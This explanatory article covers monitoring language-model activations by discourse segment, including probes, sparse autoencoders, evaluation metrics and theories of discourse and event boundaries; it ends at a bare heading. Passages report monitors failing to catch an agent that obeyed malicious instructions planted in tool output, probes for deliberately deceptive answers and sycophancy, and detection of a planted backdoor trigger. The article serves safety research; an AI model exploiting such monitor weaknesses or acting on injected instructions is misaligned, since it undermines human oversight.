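# Monitoring language model internals by discourse segment

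## Tokens, segments and what a model keeps track of

A language model computes how likely each possible token is to come next, given the text so far. Tokens are short words, fragments of longer words, and punctuation marks. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write a reply by repeating this computation, one token at a time. For each token, the model also computes thousands of numbers that the user never sees, which carry a good deal of information about the text and about what the model is likely to do next. Monitoring a model's internals means reading those numbers while the model runs and raising an alarm when they suggest a problem, such as an assistant having departed from its usual character or from the task its user set.

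The model computes new numbers at every token, but much of what a monitor should report on lasts longer. A topic may last for a paragraph, the speaker stays the same for a turn (one message by one participant), and a task or a persona (the character the model plays) may last for the whole conversation. This is why there is interest in segments, which are runs of consecutive tokens, such as a sentence, a paragraph or a turn, that a monitor treats as one unit.

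### What a model computes at one token

Take the request "Can you fix my script?" A typical model splits it into six tokens, counting the question mark. It turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer makes two additions. Its attention module brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector at "script" can come to reflect a mention of Python two lines above. Its multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each token's vector separately. Leaving out some rescaling steps, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, do in their survey of the field, the arithmetic is simple:

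activation after a layer = activation before it + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is called the residual stream. Unless otherwise specified, an activation is the value of the residual stream at one token in one layer. Because each layer adds to the sum, information can persist from early layers to late ones. The sum does not carry over from one token to the next. The vector at each new token starts from that token alone and gets information about earlier text only through attention.

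A single number in an activation tends to respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look instead for a direction, a fixed vector that stands for one concept. One way to get a direction for "this is code" is to subtract the average activation on ordinary prose from the average activation on many snippets of code. The projection of an activation onto the direction then measures how strongly the concept is present. It is calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. In two dimensions, for example, if the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 4) has a projection of 5 and the equally long activation (4, −3) has a projection of 0. Barez and colleagues consider the idea that concepts correspond to directions a useful approximation, and list several counterexamples.

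A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to read a property off a model's activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, which amounts to projecting them onto a direction and applying a cut-off. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) averaged Mistral-7B's activations over chunks of text, mostly paragraphs, and trained standard classifiers to label each chunk's genre as instructions, explanation, speech, narrative or code. On text they had generated for the purpose, the best classifier reached an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no misses and no false positives. On web pages in eight less distinct categories, the best score was 0.71.

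Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not require anyone to decide beforehand what to look for. It is a second network, trained to rebuild each activation accurately as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Each entry is called a feature. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses dictionaries of 65,536 features for activations of 4,096 numbers, with 128 features active on average. On a line of Python, the active features might include one for programming, one for opening brackets and one for the word "row". Features may not have such clear meanings, and researchers work out what each one stands for afterwards, from the texts on which it is most active.

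### A conversation to follow

Suppose a user pastes in a Python script that crashes whenever a data file contains an empty row, and asks for a fix. The assistant provides one. The user thanks it and says everything is taking far too long because their father died last week and they have hardly slept. The assistant offers sympathy without discussing the code. Then the user writes, "Anyway, now it drops the header row too," and the assistant returns to the script. The exchange has six turns and perhaps 400 tokens.

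| Fact | Coding request and fix | Disclosure and reply | Return to the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current word, its grammar, the likely next word | New at every token | New at every token | New at every token |
| Speaker | User, then assistant | User, then assistant | User, then assistant |
| Topic | The crash | A bereavement | The missing header |
| Task | Repair the script | On hold | Repair the script |
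| Persona | Helpful assistant | Helpful assistant, if it holds | Helpful assistant, if it holds |

The rows below the table's first describe discourse state, which is information that stays in force across many tokens. These facts can change at different times. At the disclosure, the topic changes but the task only pauses, so a monitor that treated every departure from code as an abandoned task would raise a false alarm. The pronoun "it" in the fifth turn makes sense only because the script is still part of the context after an exchange about something else. The persona is most at risk of changing at the disclosure. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) found that coding requests keep models in their default character and that emotional disclosures tend to push them out of it.

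A lasting fact need not show up as a lasting signal. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, extracted directions for 171 emotion words from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Projections onto these directions followed the emotion relevant to the current text, and did not stay raised for as long as a character was supposed to feel it. The researchers then trained a probe to find a constant emotional state. It did well above chance on held-out dialogues like those it was trained on, but on ordinary documents it responded weakly, and mostly to passages with little emotion. They suspect that any lasting state is either nonlinear or held in the stored information that attention can retrieve later. If so, the user's grief might leave no readable trace at the words "header row" and reappear a moment later, when the model sets the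 tone of the assistant's reply.

### Why a reading at every token serves lasting facts badly

One problem with monitoring features at every token is the number of readings. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) consider a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens, with 128 active features per token at each of four layers. A per-token SAE produces about 128,000 feature readings for this conversation, while an SAE that takes in one average per turn produces about 5,000. The per-token count grows with every added word, and nearly all of those readings are irrelevant to someone who wants to know whether the assistant is still in character.

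Many of those readings also concern single words. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, illustrate this with the sentence "Photosynthesis is the process by which plants convert sunlight into energy." A feature for plant biology should be active throughout, whereas one for plural nouns is active only at "plants". They argue that standard SAEs recover too many features of the second kind because their training treats every token as unrelated to its neighbours. Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 features at random from an ordinary token-level SAE and found that 17.2 per cent represented a high-level concept that no simple rule about wording could explain. Training on averages over chunks of text raised the share to 34.8 per cent, still a minority. In the running conversation, a feature that responds to the word "died" cannot distinguish the death of the user's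 father from a program crash, since programmers also say that a process died.

A single token is weak evidence about a whole turn. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) tests language models that answer questions about another model's activations. In one test, a reader model had to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it was given only the final token's activation, and 2.10 when it was given activations from the last 50 tokens. The second score was higher than Qwen3-8B's own when it was asked the same question with the full text in view. A score of 2.10 is still poor, but the cause of a change of plan is spread over tens of tokens, and a reader given only the last one misses most of it.

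Token-level readings are still useful when exact timing matters. If a model enters a repetition loop at a particular word, for example, averaging over the turn blurs the starting point that the monitor should find.

### Measures

Most monitors produce a score, and a threshold turns the score into an alarm. Suppose a monitor scores seven assistant turns for drift away from the persona, and human readers judge that three of them drifted. The drifted turns score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the others score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.5, the monitor flags two of the three drifted turns, a true positive rate (or detection rate) of 67 per cent. It also flags one of the other four, a false positive rate (or false-alarm rate) of 25 per cent. Lowering the threshold can only raise these rates or leave them unchanged.

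AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does away with the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

The seven turns give twelve pairs of one drifted and one sound turn. The drifted turn scores higher in ten of them, so the AUROC is 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a reader with a good AUROC can still give useless yes-or-no answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.83 for one reader on detecting sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. The reader ranked the cases fairly well, but its threshold was in the wrong place.

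Correlation is the usual measure for quantities that vary by degree. Pearson's r runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, while Spearman's version compares only their rank orders. Sofroniew and colleagues correlated emotion readings taken at a single token with the average reading over the assistant's reply. The choice of token mattered a good deal, since r was 0.59 at the punctuation mark that closes the user's message and 0.87 at the colon just before the reply.

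R² gives the share of the variation in a quantity that a set of predictions accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the mean, and negative for anything worse. For a straight line fitted to the same data, R² is the square of r, so even the r of 0.87 above leaves about a quarter of the variation unexplained. Researchers use a formula of the same form, called variance explained, to measure how well an SAE reconstructs activations.

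### Decodable, used, reliable

Suppose a probe indicates that the assistant's persona slipped during its reply to the disclosure. This result might be taken as evidence for three claims, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The first is that the slip is decodable, meaning that a probe can recover it from the activations. The second is that the model uses what the probe recovers, meaning that the model's output depends on that information. The third is that a monitor can use the probe's output to flag slips reliably, catching enough of them at an acceptable false-alarm rate.

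Decodability is the easiest to show, but showing it requires controls because a flexible classifier can find patterns almost anywhere. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues repeated their genre test on a copy of Mistral-7B with random weights and got better results with the real model's activations. As another control, Barez and colleagues recommend fitting the same probe to random labels and checking how much accuracy remains. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be there in a form that the probe is too simple to extract.

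Early probing work largely assumed that the model uses the information a probe finds, as Belinkov (2021) pointed out in *Probing Classifiers*. Testing this requires removing the direction from the activation, or adding more of it, and seeing whether the output changes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this with a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, after instructing the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They broke the probe's direction into SAE features and separately ranked features by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top 100 features on each list had only 12 in common. Removing features on both lists flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent.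 These results cover one probe in one model. Activations can also affect a model's answer even when probes recover little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in image models that count objects, where swapping such activations between images changed the count the model gave.

An alarm does not strictly need proof that the model uses the information a probe detects. It is enough that the information goes with the behaviour being monitored. Barez and colleagues cite a model with a planted hidden trigger, where a simple linear probe picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99. But an alarm also needs a workable threshold, which a high AUROC does not ensure. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) monitored an AI agent that had just read malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. The monitor's AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold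 fixed in advance for 5 per cent false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions in at least one of ten attempts. The exact figure deserves some caution because Gao had set 40 cases as the minimum for a firm conclusion, but it is far below what an AUROC of 0.92 would suggest.

False alarms also accumulate as a monitor takes more readings. Gao calculates that if each reading independently has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40 per cent over ten readings and 64 per cent over twenty. On the same assumptions, a monitor that scored the three assistant turns of the running conversation would have a 14 per cent chance of a false alarm, and one that scored all 400 tokens would be almost certain to raise one. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real figure would differ, but a threshold that suits single tokens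 can still make false alarms far too likely over a whole conversation.

Timing also matters. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on responses that degenerate into endless repetition. Probes with nearly equal AUROC differed widely in how much warning they gave before the repetition began. A rule based only on response length had an almost perfect AUROC but could never give early warning, because it triggered only once the model had reached its token limit.

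## How segments and event boundaries are defined and found

A monitor that scores a conversation segment by segment needs the start and end of each segment. Chat software marks the start of every turn but not changes of topic within a turn, and two careful readers may place those changes differently. Linguists and psychologists had worked on this problem for decades before chat assistants existed. Linguists studied what makes a passage coherent, and psychologists studied when people feel that one event has ended and another has begun.

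### Segments with a purpose

*Attention, Intentions, and the Structure of Discourse* (Grosz and Sidner, 1986) defines a segment by its purpose. The person who starts the segment has a purpose, such as getting the listener to believe a fact or carry out a task, and intends the listener to recognise it. All the utterances that serve this purpose belong to the segment, even if something else comes between them. Segments can nest because one purpose can be part of another, as finding the faulty line is part of repairing a script.

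Grosz and Sidner model what the participants are attending to as a stack, a list that grows and shrinks only at its top. Each segment has a "focus space" that holds the segment's purpose and the things under discussion. This space goes on top of the stack when the segment starts and comes off when the purpose is achieved. Listeners look for the referent of a pronoun, or of a phrase like "the screw", in the top space before they try the ones below.

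In the running conversation, the script is on the stack when the user mentions their father's death. Comforting the user isn't part of repairing the script, so the new segment is an interruption. Grosz and Sidner describe several kinds. In a true interruption, such as telling the children to stop something in the middle of a story about groceries, the speaker cannot use pronouns for anything in the story until the interruption is over. A digression keeps at least one thing from the interrupted segment, and often starts with a phrase like "speaking of Bill". A flashback supplies something the speaker should have mentioned earlier. The disclosure is closest to a digression, because a complaint about how long everything is taking leads into it. When the user writes "Anyway, now it drops the header row too", the segment about the death is popped off the stack and the script is on top again, so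 "it" refers to the script. Grosz and Sidner list "anyway" as a cue phrase for a pop.

Grosz and Sidner treat some returns to an old subject, which they call "semantic returns", as pushes rather than pops. If the user and the assistant had both considered the repair finished, for example, the script would have left the stack, and the user would have had to bring it up again by name, perhaps with "Remember the script you fixed?" A monitor that tracks tasks should distinguish the two, because a pop resumes a task the user has already set, whereas a semantic return may set a new one.

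Segment purposes are hard to label automatically. Grosz and Sidner hold that there is no finite list of them, so a classifier with a fixed set of task labels will eventually be given a segment that fits none. A purpose may also be stated late. In an essay on the dangers of cinema that Grosz and Sidner analyse, the writer states the overall purpose directly only in the last of sixteen numbered clauses. They conjecture that readers form a rough version of the purpose earlier, good enough to place each new segment as it arrives. A live monitor would also have to work from a rough version before the text states the purpose.

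### Centers and clauses

Centering theory covers a smaller scale. Grosz, Weinstein and Joshi (1995), in *Centering*, describe how attention moves from one utterance to the next inside a single segment. Each utterance U mentions things that the next one might be about, which they call its forward-looking centers, Cf. They rank these by prominence, usually with the grammatical subject first. Every utterance after the first in a segment also has one backward-looking center, Cb, which links it to what came before:

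Cb(Uₙ₊₁) = the highest-ranked member of Cf(Uₙ) that Uₙ₊₁ mentions

These four sentences about the script show how the center can change: "The script crashes on an empty row. It also drops the header. A blank header breaks it. The header has three empty cells." The script is the backward-looking center (Cb) of the second sentence. It is also the Cb of the third, but the header is now the subject, which Grosz and colleagues call retaining the center. The header is the Cb of the fourth sentence, so the center has shifted. If the third sentence were "It skips blank lines too", the center would have continued. A segment reads smoothly when most of its transitions are continuations, and frequent shifts make it choppy.

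All four sentences are still about one bug. Grosz and colleagues point out that a shift of center alone does not mark a segment boundary, so the output of a probe that tracked the most prominent entity would change far too often to find segments. The theory also has no mechanism of its own for a return from a digression, because a Cb can come only from the utterance immediately before. The utterance before "now it drops the header row too" is about grief. Grosz and colleagues accept that speakers sometimes use pronouns this way, but say that the listener then has to make extra inferences, first to see that "it" refers to nothing just mentioned and then to work out which earlier context is coming back.

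Rhetorical structure theory (RST) builds segments from the bottom up. Mann (1984) introduced it in *Discourse Structures for Text Generation* for programs that write text. In the version set out by Mann, Matthiessen and Thompson (1989) in *Rhetorical Structure Theory and Text Analysis*, the smallest units are roughly clauses. Relations such as evidence, cause and contrast join units into spans, and spans into larger spans, until one structure covers the whole text. Most relations join a nucleus, the more essential part, to a satellite. In "Everything is taking too long because my father died", the delay is the nucleus and the death is a satellite that gives its cause. Words like "because" help but are optional. Mann and colleagues analyse a fund-raising letter in full and find explicit signals for only eight of its relations, so a program that searched for connectives would miss most of the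 structure.

A segment in RST can be a span of any size, so the same text has many nested sets of boundaries. Digressions fit the theory badly because, as the RST site's *Introduction to RST* describes it, related spans are virtually always adjacent. Mann and colleagues allow for interrupted spans but treat them as unusual, and in 1989 they had not yet extended the theory to dialogue. An analyst of the running conversation would have to treat the talk about the script as one interrupted span or split the transcript into separate texts.

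Moore and Pollack objected in 1992 that a single level of relations is not enough. "The file has an empty row. The script will crash" can argue for a prediction and state a cause and its effect at the same time. The choice of theory affects the labelled boundaries available for training or testing a monitor. Annotators who follow Grosz and Sidner will mark perhaps three segments in the running conversation, two of them parts of one larger segment, while annotators who follow RST will mark dozens.

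### Events and prediction errors

Psychologists have mostly studied boundaries through event segmentation theory, which Zacks, Speer and colleagues set out in *Event Perception* (2007). In this theory, a person watching someone serve coffee has a working event model, which represents who is there, what they are doing and what usually comes next. The model generates predictions and stays the same as long as they hold. Once the guest has taken the cup, the model stops being useful and prediction errors rise. According to the summary of the theory in *Organisation of event files* (2026), the mind flushes or updates the model when the errors are large enough. People experience this moment as an event boundary.

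This account has no stack. When the user returns to the script, the basic theory predicts another boundary and another update, and anything the new model contains about the script has to come from memory.

In the standard experiment, participants watch a film or follow a story and press a button whenever one meaningful unit seems to end and another begins. Panela, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Event Segmentation Applications in Large Language Model Enabled Automated Recall Assessments*, review five decades of such work. People tend to put boundaries in similar places, and those whose boundaries are closest to the group's tend to remember more of the story. The boundaries often fall at changes of place, time, character, cause or goal, and *How the brain segments experience* (2026) cites evidence that people remember material near them better. However, people vary widely in how many boundaries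 they mark. Michelmann, Norman and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models can segment narrative events similarly to humans*, used 205 people's responses to a seven-and-a-half-minute story as the standard. On first hearing, these listeners marked 26 boundaries on average, but one marked 3 and another 86.

Brain recordings provide evidence that does not depend on button presses. Baldassano, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Discovering event structure in continuous narrative perception and memory*, fitted a hidden Markov model to brain scans of people watching a film. In the model, activity in a brain region passes through a series of states, each with its own pattern, and at every moment it either stays in the current state or moves to the next. Fitting the model means finding the patterns and switching times that make the recorded activity most probable, without using any information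 about the film. The states were short in visual and auditory areas and longer in areas that combine several senses, such as the angular gyrus, where the switches matched boundaries that viewers reported. Because the model would also divide a gradual drift into separate states, the match with viewers' reports is more persuasive than the switches alone.

None of this shows that prediction error triggers an update, and there are several reasons to doubt that it is the only trigger. One is that some boundaries are predictable. Delogu, Drenhaus and Crocker (2017) note in *On the predictability of event boundaries in discourse* that readers quickly recall what they know about everyday activities. A reader who knows that people usually dry the dishes after washing them will not be surprised when the drying starts, but may still feel that something new has begun.

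Another candidate is uncertainty, which can rise before anything unexpected happens. *Dynamic prediction during perception of everyday events* (2018) gives the example of cooking a hotdog over a fire. For several minutes it is easy to say what will happen next, but once the sausage starts to brown, nobody can say exactly when it will burn. In *Multiple event segmentation mechanisms in the human brain*, Nguyen, Etzel and colleagues (2026) compared the two triggers by building one computational model that updates when its prediction error rises and another that updates when its uncertainty rises, then running both on videos of everyday activities. Each model's boundaries helped to predict where people put theirs. In an earlier study by the same group, the uncertainty model had matched people significantly better than the prediction-error model.

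Nguyen and colleagues also scanned 45 people watching four of the videos and measured how much the activity pattern in each brain region changed from one scan to the next. Patterns near the front of the temporal lobe began shifting about 12 seconds before the boundaries that other viewers had marked, and patterns in parietal areas began shifting 4.5 seconds before. The 12-second lead looks more like anticipation than a response to surprise, since viewers' delay in marking boundaries is hardly that long. Patterns across the whole brain were most stable about 12 seconds after a boundary. Error-driven and uncertainty-driven boundaries were associated with partly different regions.

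The choice of error measure also matters. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Surprise Predicts Human Event Segmentation in Story Listening*, used the language model GPT-2 as a stand-in for the listener. The simplest measure is surprisal, which is high when the model gave the actual next word a low probability. Bayesian surprise measures how much the word changes the model's predictions about what follows. An odd adjective can have high surprisal but barely change those predictions. In three stories, listeners' event boundaries were associated with rises in Bayesian surprise but not in surprisal.

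### Finding boundaries automatically

The method that takes the least computation is to use the boundaries already in the text. A chat transcript has special markers where each turn begins, and written text has blank lines between paragraphs. These boundaries are exact and can be used as soon as they appear, but they mark formatting, which may not match changes in topic. In the running conversation, the third turn thanks the assistant for the fix and then moves to the bereavement, so an average over that turn mixes the two topics. A list of ten short suggestions may contain ten line breaks without changing topic.

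#### Dips in similarity

TextTiling, which Hearst published in 1997, finds changes of topic from changes of vocabulary. It cuts the text into strips of about 20 words. At each gap between strips, it counts the words in a block of several strips before the gap and in a block after it, and compares the two lists of counts by their cosine:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is calculated the same way as a projection, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. For word counts, the cosine is 0 if the blocks share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions.

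A low similarity alone is not enough for a boundary, because some texts vary their wording throughout. TextTiling looks for a similarity that is low compared with its surroundings. From each gap it moves left for as long as the similarity keeps rising and notes the peak, then does the same to the right:

depth = (left peak − similarity at the gap) + (right peak − similarity at the gap)

Suppose a text has three strips about the script followed by three about the user's father, and the similarities at the five gaps are 0.62, 0.58, 0.21, 0.55 and 0.60. At the third gap, the left peak is 0.62 and the right peak is 0.60, so the depth is 0.41 + 0.39 = 0.80. The second gap has a depth of 0.04 because the similarity rises by 0.04 to its left and does not rise to its right. The fourth gap has a depth of 0.05, and the first and fifth have a depth of 0.

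Hearst's usual cut-off is the mean depth minus half the standard deviation. Here that is 0.178 − 0.156, or about 0.02, so the second, third and fourth gaps all pass. Another rule then removes the second and fourth, because it requires at least three strips between any two boundaries and gives precedence to the deepest gap. Cut-offs based on averages become unreliable in short texts, and most chat turns are short.

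TextTiling doesn't require word counts. A monitor could instead average a model's activations over each block and compare the averages, which would let it treat "crash" and "error" as related. Activations from the same model tend to share a large component that raises all the cosine similarities, so it helps to subtract the overall mean first. With either approach, the right-hand peak is known only after the new topic has gone on for a while, so TextTiling suits finished transcripts better than live ones.

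#### Spikes in surprise

A language model's token probabilities make prediction error easy to compute. EM-LLM, a system that Fountas and colleagues described in *Human-like Episodic Memory for Infinite Context LLMs* (2024), uses it to divide very long inputs into events that the model can later retrieve. It places a provisional boundary at token t when

−log P(token t | all earlier tokens) > μ + γσ

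where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the same quantity over a window of recent tokens, and γ sets how strict the test is. Suppose the last four tokens had surprisals of 2, 3, 4 and 3 bits. Their mean is 3 and their standard deviation is 0.71, so with γ = 1 the threshold is 3.71. A token with a probability of 1/64 has a surprisal of 6 bits and starts a new event. Real windows are longer, but the arithmetic is the same.

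This works without delay, and the moving window adjusts for text that is hard to predict throughout. Its weakness, as Kumar and colleagues' result suggests, is that a file name or an unusual surname can be just as improbable as the first word of a new topic. EM-LLM partly makes up for this with a second step that uses attention keys, the vectors stored for each token so that later tokens can look it up. This step moves the provisional boundaries so that keys within an event are more alike and keys in different events are less alike.

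#### Switches between hidden states

Baldassano and colleagues' method carries over to language models with few changes. The activation at each token, or an average over each sentence, replaces the brain scan. The analyst chooses a number of states K and starts with a guess at each state's mean activation. The algorithm then computes the probability that each token or sentence belongs to each state, given that states can occur only in order, and recomputes the means with those probabilities as weights. It repeats these two steps until the means barely change. To choose K, the analyst can compare how well different values fit conversations not used for fitting.

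Suppose the six turns of the running conversation have projections of 0.90, 0.80, 0.10, 0.20, 0.85 and 0.80 onto a direction for code. With K = 3, the best division is into consecutive pairs of turns, with means of 0.85, 0.15 and 0.825. The states can only follow one another in order, so the model cannot go back to its first state and assigns the return to the script to a new one. An analyst can recognize the return only by comparing the means afterwards. A hidden Markov model that allows moves back to earlier states would label the first and last pairs alike, but it can also switch rapidly between states on noisy token-level data. For example, punctuation marks may resemble one another more than they resemble the words around them. Averaging over sentences reduces this problem.

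Like TextTiling, the full method uses later text to place earlier boundaries. A live monitor can instead use change detection on a series of turn scores, which does not need the rest of the conversation.

### Scoring a set of boundaries

Counting only exact matches is a harsh way to score boundaries, because a program that places a boundary one sentence late gets one miss and one false alarm, the same as a program that places it twenty sentences late. People often disagree by about a sentence. Grosz and Sidner report that when Mann asked several people to segment dialogues, their divisions were roughly the same but differed over the utterances at the edges of segments.

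Beeferman, Berger and Lafferty proposed a more forgiving score, Pₖ, in 1999. It slides a window along the text and checks whether each pair of sentences k apart is in the same segment. Pₖ is the share of pairs on which the program and the reference differ, so lower is better. The usual k is half the average length of a reference segment. Pevzner and Hearst's WindowDiff (2002) also slides a window along the text, but it counts an error whenever the program and the reference have different numbers of boundaries inside the window.

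Suppose a text has 24 sentences, with reference boundaries after sentences 8 and 16. Each segment is 8 sentences long, so k = 4 and there are 20 windows.

| Program's boundaries after sentence | Kind of mistake | Pₖ | WindowDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 16 | One boundary a sentence late | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 16 | One boundary missing | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 8, 10 and 16 | One extra boundary | 0.10 | 0.20 |

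Both scores penalise the late boundary half as much as the missing one, but they differ on the extra boundary after sentence 10. Two of the four windows that contain it also contain the real boundary after sentence 8. Pₖ counts no error in those two windows, because the sentences it compares are correctly placed in different segments. WindowDiff counts an error, because there are two boundaries where there should be one. WindowDiff's stricter count is more useful for a monitor that starts a new average at every boundary, because each extra boundary leaves less text to average over.

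### How closely models match people

Michelmann and colleagues gave GPT-3 the transcripts of three stories and asked it to copy them word for word, starting a new line whenever one event ended and another began. In a second version of the prompt, they asked for long events. They compared the line breaks with a human consensus, the moments when unusually many listeners had pressed a button to mark a boundary. They measured the difference with the Hamming distance, the share of sentence breaks on which the two sets of boundaries disagree.

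| Story | Consensus boundaries | GPT-3 | Distance | GPT-3, long events | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieman, first hearing | 19 | 23 | 0.255 | 14 | 0.223 |
| Pieman, second hearing | 20 | 23 | 0.245 | 14 | 0.191 |
| Monkey in the Middle | 43 | 88 | 0.250 | 59 | 0.193 |
| Tunnel Under the World | 30 | 139 | 0.264 | 76 | 0.168 |

With the original prompt, every distance was smaller than if the same number of boundaries had been placed at random. GPT-3 was also closer to the consensus than the average listener. For Pieman on first hearing, the average distance was 0.261 for GPT-3 over repeated runs and 0.281 for individual listeners. On second hearing, the listeners' average fell to 0.252 and the difference was no longer significant.

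The distance measure favors methods that mark few boundaries. The figures for Pieman are consistent with a transcript that has 94 sentence breaks. A program that marked no boundaries would disagree with the first-hearing consensus on 19 of the 94, for a distance of about 0.20, and would beat GPT-3. The same arithmetic implies that about 9 of GPT-3's 23 boundaries fell on the same sentence breaks as the consensus, compared with about 5 expected from random placement. GPT-3 therefore did find event boundaries, but it missed about half of those that people agreed on. Part of its advantage over individual listeners must come from the listeners who pressed the button dozens of times.

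A finer comparison used the probability GPT-3 assigned to a line break at each point in the story. For Pieman, the log of this probability correlated with the log of the share of listeners who pressed the button, at r = 0.31 on the first hearing and 0.36 on the second. For Monkey in the Middle, the correlation was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation.

Panela and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4 and LLaMA 3. Twenty people read three passages of about 1,500 words from Trevor Noah's memoir *Born a Crime*, printed without paragraph breaks, and drew a line wherever a large event ended. Each model segmented each passage 20 times at each of three randomness settings. People's boundaries agreed better with the models' than with one another's. One would expect this if the models' boundaries resemble an average reader's, since individuals usually differ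 more from one another than from their average. The agreement doesn't show that the models perceive events as people do, because the memoir came out in 2016 and the models may have seen it in training with its original paragraph breaks.

The listeners and GPT-3 in Michelmann and colleagues' study also had different information. The listeners had to mark boundaries as the story went on, whereas GPT-3 received a whole passage before placing any, but the listeners could hear pauses and intonation.

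Programs do better on smaller units. Li and Carenini (2025) left segmentation out of *BeDiscovER*, their benchmark of discourse understanding, because researchers widely consider it nearly solved, with F1 scores of about 90 per cent. Segmentation here means dividing text into clause-sized units like those of RST, which can be identified mostly from grammar. The reasoning models they tested, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1, still had trouble classifying the rhetorical relations between units. A monitor can therefore find clauses and sentences reliably, but a model may not group them into the larger segments that a person would choose.

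### From human theories to activations

Most of these comparisons concern what a model writes or the probabilities it gives to words. EM-LLM (Fountas et al.) examines something more internal, a language model's attention keys. In stories where people had marked the events, keys within an event were more alike, relative to keys outside it, than they were when the text was cut at random or into equal pieces. This supports the idea of a segment as a run of tokens with similar internal states, and it makes pooling over such a run more reasonable. It doesn't show that the model does anything special at the boundary, since keys could be similar throughout an event simply because the words are about similar things.

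Researchers have also looked for discourse structure inside language models. Li and Carenini cite earlier studies that trained probes for discourse knowledge or used the models' attention networks to recover it. Those studies address whether the structure can be decoded, not whether the model uses it.

The working event model is so far only an analogy for what transformers do, and it fits poorly in one respect. A person who flushes an event model loses easy access to what was in it. A transformer keeps the stored keys of every earlier token in its context, so attention can reach the pasted script as directly after the disclosure as before it. The information a model stores at paragraph breaks may be the closest equivalent to an update, but it adds to the earlier information without replacing it.

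The same fact makes Grosz and Sidner's stack hard to test. A model could correctly take "it" to mean the script without having a stack, since attention could go straight to the right word. Probing for the script at every token of the bereavement exchange would give better evidence. If the model had something like a stack, the script should be harder to decode there than before, and should become easier to decode again at "Anyway", before the user mentions the header row. This recovery should also be weaker in a matched conversation where the user had already closed the task, because the theory predicts a push there rather than a pop.

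## What activations carry about topic, speaker and task

Probing for the script throughout the bereavement exchange would work only if a probe could decode the topic and the task from the model's activations. Researchers have decoded both from language models, along with the speaker. They have less often shown that the model uses this information, or determined whether it is present at every token or only at a few.

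### Topic and type of text

Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues trained classifiers to identify a text's genre rather than its subject, though the two often change together. For their synthetic dataset, Mistral-7B-Instruct answered 669 prompts, GPT-4 Turbo split the answers into chunks and labelled them, and people removed the mislabelled chunks. The classifiers were trained on 80 per cent of the chunks and tested on the rest, where scores rose with layer depth, up to an F1 of 0.98.

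For one class, F1 combines precision P, the share of chunks given that label that deserve it, with recall R, the share of chunks deserving the label that get it:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The reported figure is macro F1, the plain average over classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

The best score on the web pages, which came from a corpus called CORE, was only 0.71. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest this is because CORE has more classes than the synthetic texts and because its classes are more alike. A sports report, for example, resembles a news report far more than code resembles a story. When the researchers mapped the texts with a separate embedding model, the synthetic classes formed fairly distinct clusters, while the CORE classes largely overlapped.

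How the datasets were built probably matters too. The synthetic prompts were written to draw out varied categories, and each label describes a single chunk. A CORE label covers a whole page, which may open with news and end in opinion. CORE's classes are also very uneven. Only 214 of its roughly 23,300 pages are instructional, so about 43 would be in the test set, but that class counts for an eighth of the macro F1 score. If the other seven classes all scored 0.78 and this one scored 0.22, macro F1 would be 0.71. A monitor's performance on real conversations is likely to be closer to the CORE result.

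The control, a copy of Mistral-7B with random weights, still gives each word its own vector, so averaging over a chunk roughly preserves which words occurred and how often. Outperforming this control doesn't rule out shallow cues, because training could make curly brackets and question marks easier to detect in the activations. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so it is still unclear whether Mistral uses the genre information when it writes.

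#### How passages relate

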